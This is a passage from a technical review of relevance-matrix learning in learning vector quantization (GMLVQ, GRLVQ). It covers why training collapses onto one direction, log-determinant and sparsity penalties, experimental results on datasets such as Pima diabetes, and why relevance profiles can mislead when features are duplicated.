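On average, each step replaces Ω with Ω(I − ηC), where I is the identity matrix, and then rescales it. Since C does not change, t steps multiply the starting matrix by (I − ηC)ᵗ, apart from the rescaling. This is power iteration, a standard way of finding the leading eigenvector of a matrix.

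Call the eigenvectors of C v₁, v₂ and so on, with eigenvalues γ₁ < γ₂ < … in increasing order. Each step multiplies the part of Ω that lies along vₖ by 1 − ηγₖ. This factor is largest for the smallest eigenvalue, γ₁. The other parts therefore shrink relative to the part along v₁, and because the total is fixed, v₁ eventually holds all of it:

Λ = v₁v₁ᵀ.

With η = 0.1, the two factors in the example are 0.98 and 0.90. If the weights start equal, the eigenvalues of Λ are 0.85 and 0.15 after 10 average steps, 0.986 and 0.014 after 25, and 0.9998 and 0.0002 after 50.

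Biehl and colleagues also show that no other end point is stable. With the rescaling included, the average step for small η is

Ω ← Ω − η(ΩC − κΩ),

where κ is the sum of the diagonal of ΩCΩᵀ. Training comes to rest when ΩC = κΩ, which means that every row of Ω is an eigenvector of C with the same eigenvalue κ. Any eigenvector would satisfy this. But suppose the rows lie along some vₘ other than v₁, and a small disturbance adds a little of v₁. Each step then multiplies the disturbance by 1 − η(γ₁ − γₘ), which is greater than 1, so it grows until v₁ takes over.

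The rows of Ω can be any multiples of v₁ whose squared coefficients sum to 1, and every such Ω gives the same Λ. Restricting Ω to symmetric matrices, as in the first version of GMLVQ, also leads to this Λ.

Canducci and colleagues describe Λ as generally full-rank, meaning that none of its eigenvalues is zero. That is compatible with this result because the discarded directions still have some weight after any finite number of steps. Their weight vanishes only in the limit.

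The speed of the collapse depends on the gap between γ₁ and γ₂. In the example, the smaller eigenvalue of Λ falls to 1% of the larger after about 27 average steps. If the eigenvalues of C were 0.20 and 0.25 instead, this would take about 450 steps. If eigenvalues of C are exactly equal, their directions do not collapse into one, and the starting matrix determines how they share the weight. Near-ties can also make a profile unstable, because a different sample of the same data could easily reverse the order of 0.20 and 0.25, and long training would then put nearly all the weight on the other direction.

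### Why the smallest eigenvalue, and why it can be the wrong choice

The quantity κ has a plain meaning. It is the average squared distance between a prototype and its inputs, measured with Λ, again with the wrong class counted negatively. LVQ1's matrix step reduces this average. If Λ has the same eigenvectors as C, with eigenvalues σₖ, then

κ = Σₖ σₖγₖ, with Σₖ σₖ = 1.

So κ is a weighted average of the γₖ, and it is lowest when all the weight is on the smallest one. Each hundredth of the weight moved from a given direction onto v₁ lowers κ by the same amount, so spreading the weight has no benefit.

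For a cluster that contains only one class, v₁ is the direction in which the cluster varies least. Biehl and colleagues comment that distances are smallest along this direction, "which favors correct classification". Inputs of that class do look close to their prototype, but the classifier can still be useless because inputs of the other class may look just as close.

In the two-cluster example, LVQ1 moves the weight onto the first feature because 0.2 is less than 1.0, even though the classes do not differ on that feature. The prototypes have the same value on the first feature, so as long as the second feature has any weight left, every input keeps its nearest prototype, C stays the same, and the shift continues. After 50 steps the classifier still makes practically no errors, but the first feature has 99.98% of the total relevance despite playing no part in any decision. In practice the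 two prototypes would differ slightly on the first feature, so errors would appear before the weight on the second ran out, and those errors would change C.

LVQ1 learns about the other class only from such errors. Suppose that a tenth of the inputs nearest to prototype A belong to class B, and that they lie four units away along the second feature, with the same spread as before along the first. Then

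C = 0.9 × [0.2 0; 0 1.0] − 0.1 × [0.2 0; 0 16] = [0.16 0; 0 −0.70].

The smallest eigenvalue now belongs to the second feature, and training keeps the informative direction. A modest share of points from other classes was enough to reverse the relevance profile. Biehl and colleagues write more generally that in mixed clusters the selected direction reflects the cluster's composition as well as its shape.

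C cannot be computed from the data in advance because it depends on where the prototypes settle and which inputs they attract, and both depend on the distance that is still being learned. Biehl and colleagues state that the final Λ is unique only for a given C, and that C can differ between randomized runs on the same data. Their theorem explains why each run ends with a single direction, but it does not guarantee that two runs end with the same one.

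### A penalty against collapse

Biehl and colleagues add a term that raises ln det Λ, the logarithm of the product of Λ's eigenvalues, to keep training from eliminating the other directions. For a fixed sum of eigenvalues, this product is largest when they are all equal. The logarithm falls without limit as any eigenvalue approaches zero, so the term penalizes the complete loss of a direction. Schneider and colleagues built the same idea into GMLVQ's cost function and tested its effect on error rates.

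The strength of the term is a number μ that the user chooses, which has no connection with the μ(x) in the GLVQ cost. The gradient of ln det Λ with respect to Ω is 2Ω⁻ᵀ, where Ω⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of Ω. Up to constants, the average step before rescaling becomes

Ω ← Ω − ηΩC + ημΩ⁻ᵀ.

(The 2009 report prints the last term with a minus sign where it introduces the rule and with a plus sign where it analyses it. The plus sign is the one that raises the determinant.) Including the rescaling as before, training comes to rest when

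ΩC − κΩ = μΩ⁻ᵀ.

Multiplying both sides by Ωᵀ from the left turns ΩᵀΩ into Λ and the right-hand side into μI, so that Λ(C − κI) = μI and

Λ = μ(C − κI)⁻¹.

Here κ is the average signed distance minus μ times the number of features. In practice one chooses μ, and the requirement that the diagonal of Λ sum to 1 then determines κ. Λ has the same eigenvectors as C, and its eigenvalues are

σₖ = μ / (γₖ − κ).

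All of these must be positive, so κ has to lie below the smallest eigenvalue of C.

For the two-cluster example, with eigenvalues of 0.2 and 1.0, it is easiest to pick κ and work out the μ that goes with it. At κ = 0 the eigenvalues of Λ are μ/0.2 = 5μ and μ/1.0 = μ. They sum to 1 when μ = 1/6, which gives 0.83 and 0.17. Other choices run from near-collapse to near-equality:

| κ | Penalty strength μ | Weight on the first feature | Weight on the second feature |
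|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| −1 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| −10 | 5.29 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

As κ approaches 0.2 from below, μ goes to zero and the collapse returns. As κ becomes very negative, μ grows without limit and the distance approaches the ordinary Euclidean one. The case κ = 0 exists only if all the eigenvalues of C are positive, and it gives a Λ proportional to C⁻¹. For a prototype at the centre of a pure cluster, this is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a gap relative to the spread of the data in that direction. Biehl and colleagues caution that the interpretation fails outside that case.

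When μ is small, the weight on each minor direction is about μ/(γₖ − γ₁). The penalty therefore returns more weight to directions whose eigenvalues are closer to the smallest one, with no separate adjustment for how well they distinguish the classes. In the example, even a penalty of 5.29 leaves the uninformative feature with slightly higher relevance. At κ = 0 the relevances are 0.83 and 0.17, but the prototypes differ only on the second feature, so the decision weights have magnitudes 0 and 3.3. The penalty keeps the classifier from losing the direction it needs, but the relevance profile still ranks the features in the wrong order.

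It also needs the inverse of Ω at every step, which takes a lot of computation when there are many features. But it avoids the numerical problems that come with nearly singular matrices, those with an eigenvalue close to zero.

### One matrix for all prototypes

The argument so far assumes that each prototype has its own matrix. If all prototypes share one matrix, C becomes an average over all the training examples, each measured from its nearest prototype. The same derivation holds if the prototypes and the nearest-prototype assignments stay fixed, and Λ again converges to the direction of the eigenvector of C with the smallest eigenvalue. Biehl and colleagues concede that this eigenvector's meaning is less obvious, because C now combines differences from several prototypes.

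Suppose classes A and B each have one cluster, and the clusters are equal in size. The variances on the two features are 0.2 and 1.0 in A, and 1.0 and 0.2 in B. Separate matrices would keep the first feature for A and the second for B. The shared C averages the variances to 0.6 on both features, so the theory predicts no collapse. GMLVQ's single matrix did collapse in the 2006 experiments on crossed clusters, which have a broadly similar layout. But those clusters overlap, so the assignments may not stay fixed, and GMLVQ follows a different rule from the one in the theory.

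### GMLVQ's own cost

In an analysis published in *MIWOCI Workshop* (Schleif and Villmann, 2013), Harm de Vries treats GMLVQ training as minimizing the cost with the diagonal sum of Λ held at 1, and derives conditions that any minimum must satisfy. The results apply to any training algorithm that reaches a minimum, whether or not it uses gradient steps.

The role of C now falls to a matrix Γ. It adds up u⁺u⁺ᵀ over the training examples and subtracts u⁻u⁻ᵀ, where u⁺ and u⁻ are the gaps to the nearest right and nearest wrong prototypes. The factors g⁺ and g⁻ from the training step weight the two parts. At a minimum every row of Ω must be an eigenvector of Γ, all with the same eigenvalue, and de Vries argues that this eigenvalue is zero because multiplying Ω by a constant does not change the cost. The formulas confirm it. For every example g⁺d⁺ equals g⁻d⁻, so the two parts of Γ cancel exactly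 when measured with Λ. The condition for a minimum is therefore

ΩΓ = 0.

If Γ has exactly one zero eigenvalue, with eigenvector g₁, then Λ must equal g₁g₁ᵀ. If Γ has n zero eigenvalues, Λ can have from one to n directions.

This is weaker support for a single direction than it may look. Two equal smallest eigenvalues would be a coincidence for LVQ1 with a fixed C, but Γ changes whenever Λ does, and de Vries notes in a footnote that the power-iteration argument therefore does not strictly carry over. Moving weight between two directions changes how useful each is, so training may well settle where both are equally useful. Γ would then have two zero eigenvalues as a result of training, not by coincidence. With three or more classes this is to be expected, since one direction may separate the first class from the second while another separates the third from both.

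De Vries's second argument concerns noise. Weight on a feature that contains only noise adds about the same amount to d⁺ and d⁻, so the denominator of μ(x) penalizes it on every correctly classified example. Removing directions that don't help separate the classes therefore lowers the GMLVQ loss. This is a good reason to expect few directions, but it does not imply that only one of several useful directions will remain.

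He also expects that a loss function without the denominator, like that of LVQ2.1, would not lead to low rank. This is doubtful if the diagonal of Λ must still sum to 1. With fixed prototypes and assignments, the sum of d⁺ − d⁻ over the examples is, like κ, a weighted average of eigenvalues, so minimizing it again puts all the weight on one direction.

For two classes with one prototype each, a short calculation gives a firmer result. Take any Λ, let δ = w₁ − w₂, and compare it with

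Λ′ = Λδδᵀ Λ / (δᵀΛδ),

which has a single direction. Since Λ′δ = Λδ, the difference between an input's two distances is the same under both matrices, and so is every decision. But no distance is larger under Λ′ than under Λ, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives (uᵀΛδ)² ≤ (uᵀΛu)(δᵀΛδ) for every gap u. Thus the numerator of μ(x) stays the same and the denominator stays the same or shrinks, which can only lower the cost of a correctly classified example. If the classifier makes no training errors, some matrix with one direction is at least as good as any other matrix, whatever the prototypes. For misclassified examples the effect is reversed, so when the classes overlap heavily a second direction may pay for itself.

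With the two clusters at (0, 0) and (0, 10), GMLVQ's cost favors the second feature, which separates the classes, whereas LVQ1's rule favors the first. The cost is lower when μ(x) is lower. For the input (0.4, 1) from class A, μ(x) is about −0.70 with 99% of the weight on the first feature, −0.97 with equal weights, and −0.98 with all the weight on the second. Once the weights are equal, moving the rest of the first feature's weight to the second barely improves the cost, which suggests why the collapse can be slow or incomplete in practice.

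So the 2009 theorem does not show that GMLVQ keeps the direction in which each class varies least. Both methods tend towards low rank, but for GMLVQ part of the evidence is experimental. *Large Margin Linear Discriminative Visualization by Matrix Relevance Learning* (Biehl, Bunte and colleagues, 2012) reports low-rank matrices on a few benchmark problems, and describes the stationarity condition as an eigenvalue problem with "one or several" strongly dominating eigenvectors. *Stationarity of Matrix Relevance LVQ* (Biehl, Hammer and colleagues, 2015) returns to LVQ1-type rules and also describes one or very few non-zero eigenvalues, which it confirms on example data sets. A 2016 review, *Prototype based models in machine learning*, still calls the tendency an empirical observation, for GMLVQ as well as for the simpler rule. Michael Biehl, who co-wrote the original theorem, wrote in Schleif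 and Villmann's volume that LVQ1 and GLVQ converge very differently in practice for reasons not yet fully understood.

### What the collapse does to the prototypes

Each prototype update contains the factor Λ(x − w). Once Λ gives a direction zero weight, the prototypes stop moving along it, and their positions along it no longer affect any distance. In the example, if GMLVQ has put all its weight on the second feature, moving prototype A from (0, 0) to (500, 0) changes no decision.

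De Vries concludes that prototypes represent their classes in the space that Ω maps them to, but not necessarily in the original space. A prototype that started at its class average may still look typical, but the trained classifier provides no evidence that it is. This matters when comparing prototypes to find out which class a high feature value favours. He proposes removing the part of each prototype that lies along the lost directions. The resulting prototype is unique and classifies identically, but it is zero on features without relevance, and zero is a typical value only if the user has centred the data.

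### Fewer parameters and less overfitting

Biehl and colleagues offer this collapse to a single direction as the reason matrix learning had shown little overfitting on real data, despite its many parameters. A full matrix for N features has on the order of N² adjustable numbers, while a single direction has only N. With 30 features, a symmetric matrix has 465 separate entries and a single direction has 30.

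The explanation is plausible, and the review repeats it, but it was proposed after the observation, and counting parameters does not test it. Training still searches the whole space for the direction it keeps, so the final count may understate how freely the method can fit the sample. The 2006 error bound offers a second explanation that doesn't depend on the collapse.

Researchers also disagree about whether the collapse helps in practice. Biehl lists low rank as a protection against overfitting, but in the same 2013 volume Barbara Hammer writes that the metric eventually degenerates and that this "usually results in a decreased classification accuracy". She adds that accuracy can fall even on the training data if the optimization runs to convergence. Both can be right about different problems. One direction is enough to separate two well-separated classes, and having few parameters helps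 when examples are scarce, but if a problem needs two directions, the classifier loses information when training removes the second.

Low error on new data would not show that a relevance profile is reliable. Lövdal and Biehl warn that the choice of leading direction may depend strongly on the starting conditions and the particular training set, and they call the result a possibly overfitted relevance analysis. They consider it very likely that the discarded directions still contain information about the classes. If several directions separate the classes about equally well, a classifier can generalize well with any of them, but its profile shows only the features in the direction it kept.

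## Experiments that change how the matrix is trained

Researchers have altered the training of the relevance matrix in two opposite ways. Some add a penalty that preserves more directions than training would otherwise keep, and others push the classifier to use fewer features. They judged the results mainly by error rates, but their experiments also give some idea of how much a relevance profile depends on a setting the user picks.

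### When a lower cost means more errors

Schneider and colleagues were more concerned about the matrix collapsing onto a single direction than about overfitting, which had been weak in earlier work with matrix learning. As the matrix collapsed, the error rate either stayed constant or rose on the training and test data together.

Schneider and colleagues trace the joint rise in training and test error to the cost function, whose minimum need not be the point with the fewest errors. The function decreases as the margin widens, where the margin is the difference between an example's distance to the nearest wrong prototype and its distance to the nearest right one. Training can widen the margin of many easy examples by deleting a feature that only a few hard examples need. Overfitting does not explain the rise, because an overfitted classifier does well on its training data.

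When Φ(μ) = μ, the cost can fall even though the number of errors rises. Suppose that deleting a feature moves 20 easy examples from μ(x) = −0.90 to −0.95, which lowers the cost by 1.0. If the deletion also moves nine hard examples from −0.05 to 0.05, all nine become errors but add only 0.9 to the cost, so the total still falls by 0.1.

According to them, GRLVQ is more vulnerable to this than GMLVQ because GRLVQ has to select among the original features, whereas GMLVQ's matrix can combine several of them in the one direction it keeps.

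### The log-determinant penalty

The remedy is the log-determinant term from the analysis of LVQ1, now as part of the GLVQ cost. An earlier version of the study, which Schneider and colleagues issued as a report in 2008, writes the new cost as

E − (μ/2) ln det(ΩΩᵀ),

where μ is again the strength of the penalty and not μ(x). The term does not contain the prototypes, so their training step stays the same. For GRLVQ it becomes the sum of the logarithms of the feature weights.

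If Ω is square, ΩΩᵀ and Λ have the same determinant. But if Ω has only M rows for N features, Λ has at least N − M zero eigenvalues, so its determinant is always zero and the logarithm of the determinant is undefined. The M × M matrix ΩΩᵀ has only the M eigenvalues that can differ from zero, and the penalty pulls these towards 1/M.

The logarithm makes the penalty steep near a complete collapse and much flatter elsewhere. With two directions, changing the eigenvalues from 0.9999 and 0.0001 to 0.99 and 0.01 raises ln det by 4.6, while going from there to two equal eigenvalues raises it by only another 3.2. A weak penalty can therefore prevent a complete collapse and still leave the eigenvalues very unequal.

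### Two crossed clusters

The first test used two elongated clouds of points that cross in the plane. In the 2008 version, each cloud had a standard deviation of 3.0 along its length and 0.5 across it. For the 2010 article, Schneider and colleagues drew ten data sets and trained for 100 passes through each.

With one shared matrix, the eigenvalues reached 1 and 0 within ten passes. The direction with eigenvalue 1 was the one in which one class varies least around its prototype. This suited that class, but the classifier made many errors on the other. Minimising GMLVQ's cost function does not generally lead to a low-variance direction, but it did on these data.

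Separate matrices give a much better solution because each prototype can keep the narrow direction of its own cloud. But training became unstable, because points where the clouds cross are close to both prototypes under these distances. The factor g⁺ in the training step is 0.5 when both distances are 1 and 50 when both are 0.01. This factor multiplies the difference between the point and the prototype, which shrinks only tenfold, so the prototype's step becomes ten times larger. A single point could move a prototype far from a good position, and the error curve showed sudden peaks.

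A weak penalty removed the peaks. The error settled at 9%, with mistakes only where the clouds overlap. In the 2008 version, a strength of 0.01 was enough, and it left eigenvalues of about 0.99 and 0.01. So the classifier became stable while each prototype still relied almost entirely on one direction. Schneider and colleagues compared the lowest errors reached with and without the penalty and found that it did not reduce accuracy. It doesn't seem to have improved the best accuracy either.

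A stronger penalty raised the error to 13% in the 2010 experiments. In the 2008 version, which used somewhat different settings, the error rose to about 20% once the eigenvalues were near 0.8 and 0.2. These clusters need a distance that is close to one-dimensional for each class, and the penalty does not account for that. When the 2008 study added three features of random noise, the instability was milder, and the penalty again reduced it.

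### Diabetes

The Pima Indians Diabetes data set describes 768 women by eight features, and the task is to predict whether a woman shows signs of diabetes. The larger class has 500 members, so always choosing it would be wrong for 35% of the women. Schneider and colleagues trained classifiers with one prototype per class on two thirds of the data, measured the error on the rest, and averaged it over 30 random splits.

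Without the penalty, GRLVQ quickly put its weight on one feature, plasma glucose concentration. This is medically plausible, as the authors note. GMLVQ settled on a single direction just as quickly. The errors on the held-out third were as follows.

| Method | 2008, no penalty (%) | 2008, best penalty (%) | 2010, best penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRLVQ | 25.9 | 24.8 | 25.2 |
| GMLVQ, full matrix | 23.8 | 23.4 | 23.4 |
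| GMLVQ, two rows in Ω | 23.8 | 23.4 | 23.3 |

The gains are small. Each held-out third has 256 women, so 0.4 percentage points corresponds to one woman. Schneider and colleagues also identified the best penalty from the same held-out errors they report, which makes the penalty look slightly better than it is. They say they were studying the effect of the penalty, not trying to build the best classifier.

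The penalty seems to have corrected a different fault in each method. GRLVQ's error reached a minimum during training and then rose, and a small penalty lowered the error on both training and held-out data. This is consistent with GRLVQ oversimplifying without the penalty. With GMLVQ, the penalty lowered the held-out error but raised the training error, as expected if it reduced overfitting. Stopping the training early did not achieve the same result.

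GRLVQ was also very sensitive to the penalty strength. In the 2008 version, the best strength was 0.024, and strengths above 0.07 gave a higher error than no penalty. GMLVQ tolerated a wider range of strengths.

The penalty changes the weights far more than it changes the error. As its strength grows, GRLVQ's largest relevance and GMLVQ's largest eigenvalue both fall smoothly towards one eighth, the value at which all eight relevances or eigenvalues are equal. For GRLVQ, the strongest penalties reduce accuracy too much, but a wide range of weaker ones remains acceptable. Two users who chose slightly different strengths could therefore publish noticeably different relevance profiles with nearly the same error rate.

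The classifier with two rows in Ω shows the problem most clearly. In the 2008 version, its error stayed at its lowest for every strength above 0.8, including the setting of 2.0 that made the two eigenvalues equal. But with two prototypes, only one direction can affect a decision. Write the matrix as

Λ = ½(aaᵀ + ccᵀ),

where a and c have length 1 and are at right angles. Because the eigenvalues are equal, we can turn this pair so that c is perpendicular to the difference between the prototypes. Then Λ(w₁ − w₂) is a multiple of a, and c drops out of every decision. Its eigenvalue is still 0.5, so exactly half of the total relevance belongs to a direction that the classifier never uses to decide. If training pushed a full matrix for eight features all the way to equality, the share would be seven eighths. This is the earlier problem of a relevant feature without effect, and here a penalty that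 slightly lowered the error produced it.

The same algebra limits what users can conclude from the maps that the penalty improves. When Schneider and colleagues plotted the women's data with Ω, the points fell on a line without the penalty and spread over the plane with it. The researchers judged that the classes separated more clearly in the second plot. In one run of the 2008 version, the penalty also reduced the error on the whole data set from 23.8% to 22.4%. The second plot is easier to look at, but the classifier's border in it is a straight line halfway between the two prototypes, so a point's position along that line doesn't affect the diagnosis.

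### Glass and letters

With more classes, more directions can affect decisions, so a matrix that weights directions evenly is not necessarily wasteful. The Glass Identification data set has nine features and only 214 samples, spread very unevenly across six types of glass. Schneider and colleagues averaged over 200 random splits and found much less collapse than on the diabetes data. A small penalty still lowered the validation error, while the training error rose. It helped most when each prototype had its own matrix, because those classifiers depended heavily on which samples were in the training set.

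With two rows in Ω, however, the penalty made no clear difference. The error stayed near 41% at every penalty strength, and without the penalty the largest eigenvalue varied between 0.6 and 0.8 from run to run. The authors suggest that two dimensions may be too few for these data. Allowing more rows lowered the error to 38.1% and then 37.2%, and adding the penalty lowered it by another one or two percentage points.

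For these larger matrices, the best penalty strengths gave almost equal eigenvalues. Schneider and colleagues take this as a sign that the new features, the combinations that Ω computes, are equally important for the classification. This reading is generous because the penalty itself pushes the eigenvalues together. A gain of one or two points suggests that somewhat more even eigenvalues help, but it is little evidence that the combinations matter equally.

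The Letter Recognition data set contains 20,000 images of the 26 capital letters. A small penalty improved both GRLVQ and GMLVQ with a shared matrix, by about two percentage points for GMLVQ with three prototypes per letter. The best penalty strength was the same with one prototype per letter as with three, and the eigenvalues were nearly the same, so users can probably set the penalty and the number of prototypes separately. Giving each prototype its own matrix reduced the error to 12%. The penalty brought no further improvement there because the experiments showed no overfitting or oversimplification for it to correct.

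Besides the computation needed for the matrix inverse, the only drawback they list is that the benefit depends heavily on the strength, which the user has to find by validation.

### A limit on the number of directions

In *Limited Rank Matrix Learning, discriminative dimension reduction and visualization*, Bunte, Schneider and colleagues (2012) fix the number of rows in Ω before training, as a hard limit rather than a penalty. This reduces the number of adjustable values and can save a lot of memory and computing time when the data have very many features.

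An earlier report, *Discriminative Visualization by Limited Rank Matrix Learning* (Bunte, Schneider and colleagues, 2008), tested matrices with fewer rows on the 16-feature image regions from the first GMLVQ experiments. With one prototype per class, accuracy was 83.5% for two rows and about 88% for any number from five to the full 16.

With the tightest limit, two rows, different random starts could also lead to very different matrices, and accuracy varied more between runs. If a problem needs more than two directions, training has to leave some out, and which ones it leaves out can depend on the start. There is therefore a considerable risk that a profile from a single run will mislead the user.

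Two rows were enough for the gene-expression data in the same report. One data set had 83 tumour samples of four types and the other had 60 cell lines from eight kinds of tissue, each with 50 preselected genes. The resulting maps separated the tumour types perfectly and the cell lines with an average accuracy of 97.7% over ten runs. But Bunte and colleagues measured accuracy on the same samples they trained on. With 50 genes and so few samples, these results are good evidence that the maps are readable, but not that the classifiers would work on new patients.

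Limiting the number of rows does not limit the number of features, since even a single row can contain a non-zero entry for every gene. The limit sets only the maximum number of directions. Training can still collapse onto fewer, so Bunte and colleagues suggest adding the log-determinant penalty to make training use them all.

### Penalties that remove features

Training drops a feature only if it brings every entry in that feature's column of Ω to zero. Users want to drop features when measurements cost money or when a profile is too long to read.

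Riedel, Rossi and colleagues (2013), in *Regularization in Relevance Learning Vector Quantization Using l1-Norms*, use an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights. Their weights λⱼ are the square roots of the relevances. This matters because the relevances always sum to 1, so penalizing their sum would have no effect. The sum of their square roots ranges from 1, when one feature has all the relevance, to √N, when all N features share it equally, so lowering it favours using fewer features.

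Riedel and colleagues tested the penalty with GRLVQ on infrared spectra of five types of coffee, with 5,000 spectra per type and 200 wavelength bands. Accuracy was 83.96% before they introduced the penalty. As they increased its strength, the profile became sparser, and accuracy held up longer than with an older entropy-based penalty, which became unstable when weights came close to zero. They show these results as curves and do not say how many bands would be enough. Their smooth approximation of the absolute value has zero slope at zero, so weights shrink towards zero without reaching it, and the user still has to choose a cutoff.

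They also derive a version for GMLVQ but do not test it. It penalizes the largest column of Ω, measuring a column's size by the sum of its absolute entries. As written, this should work against feature selection, because it would tend to spread relevance over more features. The largest column has a size of at least 1 if one feature has all the weight, but it can be as small as 1/√N if all N features have equal weight.

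Group lasso avoids that difficulty by treating each feature's column as a unit. Brinkrolf and Hammer's *Sparse Metric Learning in Prototype-based Classification* (2020) applies it to GMLVQ with a matrix for each prototype. To compute the penalty, they sum the squared entries in each feature's column over all the matrices, take the square root, and add up the roots for all features. With a single matrix, this is Σ √Λⱼⱼ, the same quantity that the L1 method penalizes for GRLVQ.

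The penalty makes columns of Ω small but seldom exactly zero, so a second step follows. A greedy algorithm builds a new Ω one feature at a time to find a short list of features that maps the data to almost the same points as the old Ω. A brief retraining follows.

They compared this with deleting the least relevant features from a GMLVQ classifier trained without the penalty, using three data sets. The first was artificial and had 50 features, of which three determine the class, ten are linear combinations of those three, and 37 are noise. In the second, the task was to recognize six activities, such as walking and sitting, from 561 smartphone measurements. In the third, Gisette, the task was to distinguish handwritten fours from nines using 5,000 features.

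| Data and method | Accuracy, 50% of features removed | 75% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, lowest relevance deleted | 0.940 | 0.840 | 0.829 |
| Artificial, group lasso and greedy step | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.987 |
| Activities, lowest relevance deleted | 0.972 | 0.959 | 0.920 |
| Activities, group lasso and greedy step | 0.978 | 0.974 | 0.938 |
| Gisette, lowest relevance deleted | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.974 |
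| Gisette, group lasso and greedy step | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.953 |

Brinkrolf and Hammer conclude that their approach can remove more than 90% of the features without loss of performance, but the table supports this only in part. On the activities, the error rate rose from 2.2% with 50% of the features removed to 6.2% with 90% removed. On Gisette, accuracy held steady, but the classifier without the penalty was more accurate at every level shown, and its accuracy was still 0.954 when only 2% of the features remained. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached an accuracy of 0.938 on the activities with about 11 features, while the group-lasso method needed about 56.

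The ordinary relevance profile was a good guide to pruning on Gisette but a bad one on the artificial data. Since 37 of the 50 artificial features are noise, a correct ranking would allow a user to delete about 75% of the features without harm. Deleting that many lowered accuracy to 0.84, which suggests that the profile ranked some noise features above informative ones. Correlated features may be part of the reason, because a classifier can divide the weight for one piece of information among many of them.

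To reduce the number of features directly, *Enforcing Feature Sparseness while Preserving Reliable Classification for Prototype-Based Models* (Kaden, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each column of Ω by its own factor and penalizes the number of nonzero factors, known as the L0 norm. This count has no useful gradient for training, so the method replaces it with a smooth function that is zero when a factor is zero and close to one when the factor is large.

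The researchers first train an ordinary GMLVQ classifier until it stops improving. Then they freeze Ω, let the factors adjust, and slowly strengthen the penalty until performance drops. They measure performance by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. The table gives the MCC with all features, at the first statistically clear loss, and at the point where the loss is clearly greater than 10%.

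| Data | All features | First clear loss | Loss clearly above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.962 with 30 | 0.936 with 15.0 | 0.815 with 3.5 |
| Wine | 0.976 with 13 | 0.965 with 8.3 | 0.860 with 3.2 |
| Pima diabetes | 0.533 with 8 | 0.478 with 4.4 | 0.399 with 2.6 |
| Cancer patients (P-NET) | 0.680 with 60 | 0.633 with 51.8 | 0.564 with 11.8 |

The feature counts are averages over ten repetitions of five-fold cross-validation. Halving the number of features reduced performance only a little on the breast cancer data and rather more on the diabetes data, where the first statistically clear loss was already about 10%. This agrees with Schneider's results on the same diabetes data, where GMLVQ did better than a GRLVQ classifier that relied on glucose. The other measurements apparently help classification too.

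On the P-NET data, even the number of surviving features was unstable, with a final average of 11.8 and a standard deviation of 17.5. Kaden and colleagues do not report how often the same features survived, and they leave interpreting the altered matrix to future work.

### Even profiles and sparse profiles

The log-determinant penalty and the feature-removing penalties favour opposite relevance profiles, and error rates are not always enough to choose between them. For example, a dataset might contain an informative feature, an exact copy of it and a feature of pure noise. If the two prototypes differ by 2 on the informative feature and on its copy, and are equal on the noise feature, a GRLVQ classifier with relevances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 makes exactly the same decisions as one with relevances of 1, 0 and 0.

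The log penalty favours the spread-out profile, while the L1 penalty and group lasso favour the sparse one, because the square roots of its relevances sum to 1 instead of 1.7. The sparse profile is more accurate for a user who wants to know what the classifier relies on, since the noise feature affects no decision. It is worse for someone who wants every marker of a disease, because it omits a measurement that would work just as well. The data also do not determine which copy survives, and the outcome can depend on the random start.

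The bands in the coffee spectra are only six nanometres apart, and neighbouring bands usually carry similar information, so many are probably near-copies of each other. A sparse profile can therefore show that a few bands are enough for a given accuracy, but not that the bands it leaves out are uninformative. An even profile on the diabetes data can instead make features look more informative than they are, because part of its relevance comes from the penalty and has no effect on any diagnosis.

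These experiments support claims about accuracy, stable training and the number of features a classifier needs. They give much less support to the claim that a penalty makes the profile a truer explanation, because none of them compares the resulting profile with a known list of informative features. Brinkrolf and Hammer could have made this comparison with their artificial data. Three well-chosen features are enough to classify those data perfectly, but when their method was down to three features, its accuracy was only 0.87 and varied widely between the five test rounds. A list of the features chosen in each round would have shown whether the method had kept noise, or had kept redundant copies and lost information it needed.

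## One mapping, many relevance profiles

The penalties in those experiments change the relevance profile by changing the classifier. When features are highly correlated or outnumber the training examples, the profile can also change without altering any training example's distances or predicted class. Part of the profile then depends on something other than the data, such as the initial matrix.

### A duplicated feature

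Suppose a data set has three features, the second is an exact copy of the first, and training has put all the weight on one direction. Ω then has in effect a single row ω and maps each input x to one number, ωᵀx. With ω = (0.8, 0, 0.6), that number is 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₃. With ω = (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), it is 0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.6x₃, which is the same number because x₁ = x₂.

The relevances are the squared weights, rescaled to sum to 1. The first set of weights gives (0.64, 0, 0.36) and the second gives about (0.24, 0.24, 0.53), so the most relevant feature changes from the first to the third. Any amount of weight can move between the copies in this way, and the two weights can even have opposite signs. These are four of the infinitely many possibilities:

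| Weights | Relevances | Sum of squared weights | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64, 0, 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.4 |
| (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0, 0.64, 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.4 |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) | 0.24, 0.24, 0.53 | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| (2.8, −2, 0.6) | 0.64, 0.33, 0.03 | 12.20 | 5.4 |

In the last row, the weights on the copies mostly cancel, leaving the same total of 0.8 as before. Squaring removes the signs, so the copies seem to hold 97% of the relevance. The third feature has a weight of 0.6 in every row, yet its relevance ranges from 0.03 to 0.53. *Posterior regularization and attribute assessment of under-determined linear mappings* (Strickert and Seifert, 2012) gives this kind of cancellation as one reason not to treat large weights as important.

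### The null space of the data

The general rule behind the example comes from Strickert and colleagues, who worked out which changes to a linear mapping leave a given data set's mapped points where they are. Put the standardized training examples into a matrix X, one per column. Two weight vectors ω and ω′ are equivalent on these data if

ωᵀX = ω′ᵀX,

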